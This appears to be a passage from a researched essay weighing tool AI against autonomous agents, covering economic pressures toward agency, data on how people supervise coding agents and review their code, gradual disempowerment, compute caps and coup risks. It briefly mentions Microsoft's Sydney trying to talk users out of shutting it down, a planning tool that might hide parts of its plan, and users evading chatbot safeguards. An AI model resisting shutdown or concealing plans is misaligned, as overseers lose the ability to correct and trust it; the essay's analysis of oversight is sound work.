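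Commercial pressure can also have a milder effect, changing how a tool gives advice without giving it any power to act. YouTube, for example, used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes account of the later effects of each recommendation. According to a 2019 talk that Gwern cites, the switch was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and the speaker said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The recommender is still a tool in that viewers decide what to watch. But its developers now score its advice by what people do after receiving it, the same kind of scoring under which Drexler's hospital planner could do better by persuading the health board.

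Gwern suspects that even Google Maps has become an agent. He assumes that Google constantly tests variations on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and he calls the service a "secret agent". He offers no evidence about how Google runs it, but the incentive he describes is real.

He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it then behaves as a tool. If *T* is the set of tools, *A* the set of agents and *u* a measure of performance, then *T* is part of *A*, and

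max *u* over *A* ≥ max *u* over *T*

because adding options to a set can't lower its maximum. Gwern attaches conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time for its experiments to pay off. He also notes that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the two are equally intelligent.

The proof also compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a buyer gets whatever system training produced, and often can't tell whether it will hold back when it should. Similarly, a bank clerk who may sign cheques of any size can do everything a clerk with a £1,000 limit can, but banks still set limits. *u* also leaves out any value the minister places on choosing for herself.

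### A plan that includes the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described another way a tool could become an agent. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she controls, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this indirectly, as a side effect of a complicated scheme or by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

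A tool could recommend that it be turned into an agent without wanting anything. Karnofsky's program could rank "let this program run the purchasing department" first because that action scored highest, and the user could still refuse. Armstrong adds that a tool might have a motive to hide this part of its plan, but that depends on whether it has preferences of its own.

One reader objected that nobody who tells a tool to do one limited thing and then stop would expect it to create an agent, just as Google Maps doesn't answer a question about Tunbridge Wells with the route to Timbuktu. This is a fair point about a machine that carries out small tasks. But a reply in the thread pointed out that a planner can obey the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" by suggesting an agent and then stopping. Another reader asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit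 seems like a good idea at the time". Tools seem more likely to become agents in this gradual way, which doesn't require advice from a superhuman planner.

### Is agency only a small addition?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't think humans must always stay in the loop. But he disputes Gwern's claim about where intelligence comes from. A model can take trillions of learning steps from a fixed body of text, but not if it has to act and wait for a result each time. Writing about models of GPT-4's generation, he estimated that 99.9% of the computation went into predicting text, and that a small amount of further training and instructions then turned the predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent. He thinks tools and agents specialize instead of competing, and that the hard intellectual work happens in a large static model that doesn't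 act.

If Barak is right, people could have nearly all the intelligence without the agency. But by the same figures, someone who has already paid for the predictor can add agency for about a thousandth of the cost. Barak's account therefore weakens Gwern's argument about learning but strengthens his argument about money, because a company that sells only the predictor leaves the profitable step of adding agency to its competitors or customers.

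Another reply to Gwern is that most software has stayed passive. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until somebody uses them, and no self-directed versions have replaced them. Gwern's argument does seem to predict too much here. People often use a spreadsheet to work out what they think, and they can't delegate that thinking without defeating its purpose. Still, a spreadsheet can stay passive while an agent fills it in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

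Critics also reply that the market pushes towards autonomy but not towards disobedience. The owners of a trading program want it to trade without asking them, but not to pursue its own goals, which might lose their money or break the law. That is mildly reassuring about alignment, but customers still want an obedient agent that never needs to ask them.

### The record since 2012

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to take the form of tools by default, while his critics expected agents. In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, Ben_West (2023) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become useful for many more things than the tool camp had predicted, yet were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him because he would have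 expected such general ability to require agency. Oliver Habryka disagreed that the systems were so non-agentic, pointing out that the models predict humans, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that people would build agents by default and would have to coordinate to avoid it. He would consider himself very wrong if the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" five years later. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* also appeared on LessWrong, where one respondent credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

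AI companies soon made building agents their stated aim. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects announcements from 2025. Altman expected the first AI agents to "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft built its developer conference around an "age of AI agents", and Google showed an agent that could learn a task from one demonstration and repeat similar ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies did this because users wanted agents and investors were excited about them, which is Gwern's economic argument again. The announcements are good evidence that companies were trying to build agents, but weak evidence of what those agents could do.

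By late 2026 ordinary consumers could buy such agents. OpenAI launched its Dots in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request each time. In December OpenAI extended them to subscribers on a cheaper plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Its rivalry with Meta is the kind of pressure Gwern had in mind.

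METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forum post from earlier in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had estimated tenfold growth a year, which is the same pace. According to the post, growth would slow once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. This suggests that reinforcement learning was still growing from a small base, much as Barak's picture implies, and that a modest amount of it did much to turn predictors into agents.

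Karnofsky thus described the first general systems better than his critics did, and Gwern predicted what people would do with them. Gwern's claim about learning was less accurate, because training models to predict static text produced far more general ability than his essay suggested.

### How people supervise agents

METR's tests measure what agents can do alone, which may be more than their users let them do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents that run on the company's models. Half of Claude Code's turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop) lasted less than about 45 seconds. In early January, only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes, while METR estimated that the company's best model could do tasks that take people nearly five hours. The two figures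 aren't directly comparable, because a machine may finish five hours of human work in minutes. Anthropic still concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

Users gave Claude Code more autonomy as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

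That is plausible, but a supervisor who interrupts 9% of turns still lets the other 91% run, and few interruptions concern what the person wants. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much, and only 5% changed the requirements. People also supervised harder work less. With customer-built agents, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic thinks both figures are probably too high.

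Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions return decisions to people, but the agent still judges which choices are worth raising, as Christiano's shopper did with the apples and oranges.

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 sessions, counting decisions instead of interruptions. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts also succeeded more often, so laziness and lack of skill aren't the only reasons people delegate. The percentages are rough because an AI model sorted and counted the decisions, but they suggest that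 people can still choose most of the aims while an agent does the work.

People review plans more carefully than individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands, so the high approval rate may be appropriate, but Anthropic believes many users were approving by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with the permission checks switched off. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking for step-by-step approval by default in new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and had an automated check block risky actions instead.

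Software developers describe the same trade-off in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study. About 31% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee said that following the agent too closely could defeat the purpose of using it, because they became "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. By Amdahl's law, the time a person spends reviewing limits how much time the agent can save.

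Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic than Anthropic about how much oversight remains once people stop approving each step. They argue that a user has to pursue her own goal, judge the agent's actions, foresee their effects and keep track of a plan that unfolds faster than she can read. After enough requests for approval she stops paying attention, and her skills fade with disuse. Anthropic's experienced users interrupt the agent more than beginners do, which is some evidence against this. But most of them are programmers, who can check code by running it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each step to be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

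Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is due more to design than to anything inevitable. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help users catch up on what the agent is doing, and they want employers to rotate supervisors and maintain their skills. They argue from earlier research and did not test these remedies. Each remedy would also take time, so a company that adopted them would lose some of the time its agents had saved.

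### Who reviews the code

Programming teams have long had a formal version of Karnofsky's last step. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and usually a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this step at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

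The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

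If these shares applied to the whole growth in volume, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. This could happen without anyone deciding that human judgement was worthless. The company had a target for output but none for review, and it met the target largely by letting changes skip the human reviewers who were delaying them.

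The company's own figures showed no harm from this. Neither the share of changes that developers later had to undo nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a strong push to use them. A manager there who wanted to restore human review would have had to argue for slower work without evidence of any damage.

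*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less uniform change in a wider sample, the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI authorship, roughly the same as before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The large fall was among accounts that run many agents at once, which had the most machine-written code to check and the lowest rate of human review. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, and it then dropped below 30%.

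Some firms have made this a rule. The security company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Online critics question the quality of code made this way, and some developers insist that people should still "own the merge button" or at least read the most important parts. Handing review to AI may not reduce the workload of people who still review code. In the paper's survey, developers whose teams had adopted AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

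## Could a society keep to tools while others use autonomous systems?

A software company that insists on human review has to compete with companies like StrongDM that forbid it. If customers can't see a difference in quality, they will buy from whoever delivers sooner, and the careful company's managers may drop the rule before they lose those customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies, arguing that firms, states and cultures that hand more over to AI will tend to displace those that hand over less. People could then permanently lose their influence over all these institutions, even if no machine ever disobeyed its operator.

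### Losing influence to obedient machines

Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on these systems' need for people. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did all this, people would still have votes, but those in power would lose less by ignoring them. The closest existing case is a state funded by oil revenue, where rulers don't need taxes from citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

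Firms have commercial reasons to prefer agents, and Kulveit and colleagues add two more pressures. Employers must pay social security contributions and meet safety rules for their staff, while few such requirements apply to AI. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over. This is especially bad for a society that wants to keep to tools, because a tool needs a competent user. If students stop applying to medical school in 2030, there may be few doctors in 2045 who can question a diagnostic system, even if the law requires a doctor to make the decision.

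States have rivals too, and a country whose officers approve every move may lose to one whose drones act without waiting for approval. Competition also affects which ideas spread. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, but if machines write ideas, recommend them and pass them on to other machines, such an idea could keep spreading. The evidence for this cultural risk is thin. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the persona in other companies' systems. The example shows that a pattern can spread through machines, but this one did little harm.

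Repairing one system can put more strain on another. Suppose a country taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for their money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. They have to trust their politicians more and have less leverage over them.

Obedience doesn't prevent any of this, because each machine follows only its own operator. Suppose every hospital manager tells her system to shorten waiting times, and each system does so by sending difficult cases elsewhere. Every manager gets what she asked for, but the hospitals keep passing the difficult cases to one another. No manager chose that result, and none can end it alone without lengthening waiting times at her own hospital.

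This argument rests on incentives, but it doesn't estimate how strong they are or how quickly they would work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that the scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, since people who lose their jobs in large numbers can still vote for a while and might vote to interrupt AI progress. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI companies will by then have the money to influence the law and public opinion. The outcome depends largely on whether voters become alarmed before they lose their political influence.

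### Taking advice or handing over

In an online debate about the paper, one critic argued that shareholders with an obedient superhuman AI adviser could avoid this by asking it whether a proposed reorganization would leave them powerless, and voting against the plan if the answer was yes. Selfishness would be enough to motivate them, so they wouldn't have to cooperate with anyone outside the company.

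One defender of the paper replied that leaders already serve their institutions as much as they direct them. A prime minister might learn from an AI that only massive government reform would keep people in power, and that the AI couldn't legally help bring it about. Another defender thought taking advice would be hopelessly slow. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that spends hours or weeks letting people reach a thoughtful decision won't survive.

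The critic then conceded that people might well let AI run their organizations, having claimed only that they would ask it for advice at some point. If an AI really is aligned with its owner, the critic thought, letting it make all the decisions is even better than taking its advice, because what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

The second defender answered with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI compete, and only the more powerful one survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but on condition that its people stay in charge. The defender expected A to survive, with no people in charge of it. The critic replied that B's AI could compete in exactly the same way as A's, as long as it kept B's people alive and let them decide what to do with the winnings in the end. The critic thought this handicap was so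 small that B should win almost half the time.

Making sure that the AI was aligned could put B at a greater disadvantage. The critic supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely, and spends a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. B then finishes first only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. It therefore wins with an aligned AI 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the time, which is a large disadvantage but one that B faces only once.

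However, human decisions still take time, and the critic's team stays competitive by leaving hardly any decisions to people. Both sides therefore expect people who insist on making most decisions to fall behind. They disagree about whether owning the proceeds is enough.

### The price of holding back

How far a society falls behind depends on whether tools delay its growth once or slow it permanently. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one lets agents run its economy while the other keeps to tools. If the second country merely starts a year late and then grows at the same 10% a year, the first stays 10% richer. If tools hold the second country to 5% a year, the gap keeps widening:

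| Years | Size of the agent economy relative to the tool economy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 2.5 times |
| 50 | 10 times |

A country that kept to tools could survive even if neighbours using autonomous agents became much richer, whereas a firm that fell this far behind its competitors would go bankrupt. The country could also buy medicines that agents had invented abroad. Its worst problem would probably be defence, since a neighbour with ten times its economy could build a much larger army. It might therefore keep to tools in its hospitals and courts but use agents to guard its computer networks.

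How much human decision-making slows an economy also depends on which decisions people keep. Deciding once a year whether hip or cataract patients should wait longer would hardly slow it, while approving every purchase would slow it a great deal. A society that reserved a few thousand slow, important decisions for people could probably sustain this for a long time, but it would still need some way to keep those decisions from becoming formalities.

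Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidize human work. One participant in the debate compared a company that employs one person at $5,000 a month and five AI workers at $1,000 each with a company that spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers. If all the workers are equally productive, the tax would have to be 400% to make an AI worker cost as much as the person. If the price of AI workers then halved, the tax would have to rise to 900%. Firms would have a strong reason to move abroad or disguise what their AI workers do, and the tax would fail altogether if foreign companies could sell the same goods untaxed.

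Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about rules that require human oversight or limit AI's autonomy. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say. They therefore expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, and think lasting ones would need international coordination.

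### Closing the gates

Aguirre wants governments to provide that coordination by closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and superhuman all at once. His plan starts by counting computation, because nobody knows how to build such systems without enormous amounts of it. The count covers every calculation that could have affected a model's output, including those used to train any earlier model that supplied its data, so a company couldn't stay under a limit by using a huge model to train a smaller one.

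Aguirre proposes two initial caps. The total computation used to produce any AI output, nearly all of it in training, could not exceed 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. A system running continuously at that speed would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. He estimates that the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

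Only a few companies could make the chips needed to break these limits. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority. Aguirre proposes building locks into the chips, like those that disable a stolen phone. A chip would do a set amount of computation and then stop until a regulator renewed its permission. It could also show roughly where it was by answering signed messages. If a reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

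The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't follow. It would then seek an agreement with China and others, with an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Conditional restraint deals with the competition problem better than unilateral restraint if each side can see what the other is doing.

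The caps on computation would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, five years of progress would let developers do with 10²⁵ operations what once took 10²⁷, so the cap would have to fall a hundredfold to have the same effect. The chips needed would also become cheaper and more common, so inspectors would have to watch many more owners.

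The plan would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties liable for any harm the systems did, even if nobody could prove negligence. Victims could sue any of the companies involved for the full amount, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small enough or guaranteed safe.

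Suppose an agent would earn a company £50 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of doing £10 billion of damage. The expected damage is £100 million a year. If victims could prove fault only one time in ten, the company would expect to pay £10 million a year and would choose the agent. Under Aguirre's rule, it would expect to pay the full £100 million and would choose the tool. But a company worth only £2 billion can't lose more than that, so it would expect to pay £20 million a year and would still choose the agent. Compulsory insurance could close this gap, and the threat of prosecution might help too.

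But liability makes companies pay for damage, and a court wouldn't recognize losing the chance to decide as damage. If an agent ran a health service well for thirty years without consulting anyone, its developer would owe nothing. A faithful superintelligence with a convincing safety guarantee could even qualify for ordinary liability, and then only the caps on computation would restrict it.

### A tool future in 2035

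*AI Pathways*, published by the non-profit Foresight Institute in August 2025, describes what a society that kept to tools might be like. In its Tool AI scenario, set in 2035, people use advanced but controllable systems, often narrow ones, that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews with experts including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek. They present it as plausible under certain conditions rather than as a forecast. Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities for future events, has questions about the scenario's milestones open until 2030.

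The scenario includes national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. People would then have an income and some economic influence even if their wages fell. But Kulveit's point about state payments also applies here, because citizens would depend on whoever ran the funds.

Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a tool future, at least for the near term. In the discussion under Foresight Institute's announcement, a project representative said that the experts mostly saw it as an interim stage, which would leave people free to build more general systems once society was better prepared. They might have answered differently if asked about keeping to tools forever. A commenter who had polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum reported that only one of 39 had voted for a ban on AI agents, though that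 question implied a permanent ban.

Keeping to tools for a limited period is much easier than keeping to them permanently. In the growth example, a country that did so for five years would face an economy 1.3 times the size of its own, a gap many voters might accept for safety. But the period has to end at some date or when some test is passed. If the test is whether agents have become safe, then once agents pass, people could hand over their decisions and would no longer have safety as a reason to keep them.

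### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that society needs such drastic measures. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organizations. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. In their newsletter of the same name, they describe AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

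On this view, competition doesn't always reward whoever delegates most. A hospital that gives an unreliable system too much freedom will harm patients, lose lawsuits and attract regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to learn from such failures and to control AI with methods other industries already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. More and more human work would be supervising machines. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would concentrate power, and would rather make society better at coping with accidents and misuse.

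Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption fits hospitals better than software. The company that He and colleagues studied let human review shrink within months because it could change its own rules, whereas a hospital needs approval from regulators and insurers. Agents can also speed up their own adoption by helping to redesign the work around them, which electric motors couldn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That looks doubtful now that AI has beaten professional canvassers in Hackenburg's fundraising experiment, although giving to charity is only a mild example of acting against one's interests.

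The larger difficulty is that courts and insurers favour human decisions only while people make fewer mistakes than AI agents. If an agent harmed fewer patients than doctors did, a hospital that kept its doctors in charge would pay higher premiums. Courts and insurers would then encourage the transfer of decisions to agents, which they had been slowing down. Slow adoption gives people time to choose which decisions they want to keep for reasons other than accuracy, but they have to use that time to reserve those decisions for people by law.

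### What governments have been asked to restrict

Three later appeals to governments drew wide attention. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including Bengio and fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

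In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks and admit outside evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

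| Proposal | Autonomy | Capability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's gates | Extra liability if the system is also general and highly capable | A cap on computation | A cap on how fast AI runs |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No limit | A ban on superintelligence until the conditions are met | No limit |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No limit | No limit | Tools for slowing AI development, but no set pace |
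| Amodei's plan | No limit | Government power to block risky training | A wait between generations of models |

Only Aguirre's plan treats autonomy as a danger in its own right, and it relies on liability rather than a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would forbid a superhuman system that only answered questions, yet allow a bank to hand its lending to an agent of human ability. OpenAI's later proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people also restricts capability rather than autonomy. These measures could keep machines within human understanding for longer, which would make oversight easier, but they wouldn't require anyone to oversee the machines.

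Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators time to test a model, but it is short by the standards of most institutions, and a parliament could hardly pass a law in that time. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR measured, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90.

### Policing the wrapper

A rule that did restrict autonomy would have to deal with wrappers like Tallinn's "master" program, which needs only a few lines:

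```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    action = ask the tool what to do next, given the results so far
    results = carry out the action
```

In 2023 a program called AutoGPT did this with GPT-4 and mostly got stuck, because the model wasn't good enough at long tasks. With a better model, the same few lines of code can produce a capable agent. Aguirre's definitions allow for this. A system counts as passive only if it would remain so "even under modest modification", and as strongly autonomous if people could easily make it so. He listed GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, which was fair given AutoGPT's record. But a superhuman planner that could work on any subject would almost certainly not count as passive, even if it only answered questions. So a system that is general and superhuman will usually count as autonomous too, and Aguirre's rules would exclude the most powerful version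 of Karnofsky's tool along with the agents.

Weaker tools would remain legal, and someone would have to stop people from wrapping them in software that makes them act autonomously. Chip controls can't do this. To protect privacy, Aguirre wants inspectors to see how much computation a company uses without seeing its data or models, so a data centre that answers doctors' questions could look identical to one that runs hospitals without doctors. The wrapper itself needs so little computation that it could run on a phone.

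The company that hosts the model is better placed to notice. A person reads about 250 words a minute, or 15,000 an hour, so an account that requests a million words an hour probably isn't passing them to one reader. The host could slow such accounts down or ask what they are for. Aguirre's more recent essays, which he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), cover limits on access and guardrails outside the model. But a patient operator could spread the work over many accounts, and a host can do nothing about a model that people download and run themselves. Aguirre says regulators should assume that people will strip any removable safeguard from such a model. A rule against wrappers would therefore also require strict limits on publishing capable models.

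Regulators could also control the points where decisions take effect, by requiring banks, pharmacies, land registries and weapons makers to refuse any order not signed by an identified person who is answerable for it. This would work even if nobody knew which model had produced the order, and many of these institutions already require signatures. The rule would cover only actions that pass through these institutions, such as money transfers, so it wouldn't stop a campaign of persuasive messages. It would also need foreign cooperation, because a company could otherwise send its orders through a country that didn't require signatures.

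A company could still hire someone just to sign off on an autonomous system's orders. A clerk who approved one every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and the records would show a human decision behind each one. An inspector who wanted to know whether she was really deciding would have to check how long she had spent, which alternatives she had seen and whether she ever refused. The inspector could also slip in orders that any attentive person would reject, as airport security managers test their staff with fake weapons. But the clerk would soon learn to catch the obvious fakes, and the inspector would still know very little about how she handled orders that were merely unwise.

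## Whose decisions would be kept, and are they worth keeping?

A rule that keeps people involved in decisions doesn't determine which people are involved. A clerk who weighed every order carefully would still decide only whether to sign it, while somebody else chose what the system was for. If one president or one company operates an intent-aligned superintelligence, nearly everyone else could lose their say even though a human made every important choice.

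### Obedience and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that making AI obey reduces the danger that a system more powerful than humanity takes control for its own ends, but increases the danger that the people it obeys use it to take control themselves. An aligned system pursues the goals of those people, whom the paper calls the alignment target. If the target is a company's board, the system gives no weight to anyone else, so there is no limit to how badly outsiders might fare.

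Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base this conclusion on the methods developers use, not on the meaning of "alignment", since the target could include every being whose interests matter morally. Training a model on human ratings, for example, works whether the raters are kind or cruel, and a small amount of further training can overwrite the model's safeguards. Without alignment methods, AI would be too unpredictable for a would-be dictator to rely on in a long plan. Corrigibility has a similar drawback, because a system that lets people correct its goals also lets whoever seizes it replace those goals.

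The tradeoff is especially awkward for anyone who wants people to keep deciding. A system is statically aligned if its goals match its operators' goals at one moment, and dynamically aligned if its goals change as theirs do. The minister needs dynamic alignment so that she can reverse her policy on hip operations. A tyrant needs it too, because he will have to revise his plans as his opponents respond.

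Tools have this problem too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that giving an AI less agency lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse. A superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, whereas a tool can't resist on purpose. Developers can train a tool to withhold dangerous answers, as they do with chatbots, but users keep finding ways around that training.

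A machine with its own conscience might refuse to obey a parliament as well as a tyrant. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a flourishing, highly intelligent agent would need a strong sense of identity and dignity, along with some willingness to choose its own projects and resist arbitrary interference. People usually admire these traits in each other, but the paper argues that they would be a danger to humanity in a very powerful AI.

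Someone who plans a coup with a tool AI that can't refuse would still need help from people who can. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI loyal to one leader could replace them all. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The probability that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the tool finds a plan that needs only ten officers, the probability rises to about 60%. If obedient machines replace all the officers, no officer is left to expose the plot.

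The tradeoff therefore applies to tools too, but less than to agents. An army of agents is much more dangerous than a tool if a crime needs many people. But good advice may be nearly as dangerous as an agent for a crime that needs few, such as releasing an engineered disease, at least if the criminal has a laboratory and knows how to work in it. The number of people needed may also keep falling. The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that strong hacking abilities will spread from one company's model to its competitors' and eventually to models anyone can download, so that a smaller group could disrupt a country's politics at a critical moment.

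### Spreading power through tools

Forethought recommends that AI companies share their most capable systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Aguirre, in his chapter for Keep the Future Human, would start by preventing the development of superhuman general AI, because such AI would concentrate power in the companies or governments that controlled it, or in the machines themselves.

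He would then use tools to spread power. Everyone would have access to an AI assistant with a fiduciary duty to put its user's interests first, as a good lawyer does. A tenant in a dispute could have advice as good as her landlord's. Governments and non-profit organizations would develop some of the AI, companies would pay the people whose data trained their models, and public funds would pay dividends, much as in the Tool AI scenario for 2035. The assistants would do more for people's decisions than these payments, which would mainly spread money. But even a well-advised tenant has little choice if one landlord owns every flat in town.

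Publishing powerful tools for anyone to download and modify is the quickest way to spread them, but Aguirre admits that this gives up most of their safeguards. He sees an "acute tension" between decentralizing AI and keeping it safe. He also doubts that open models would spread power very far, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He therefore wants strict limits on what developers may publish.

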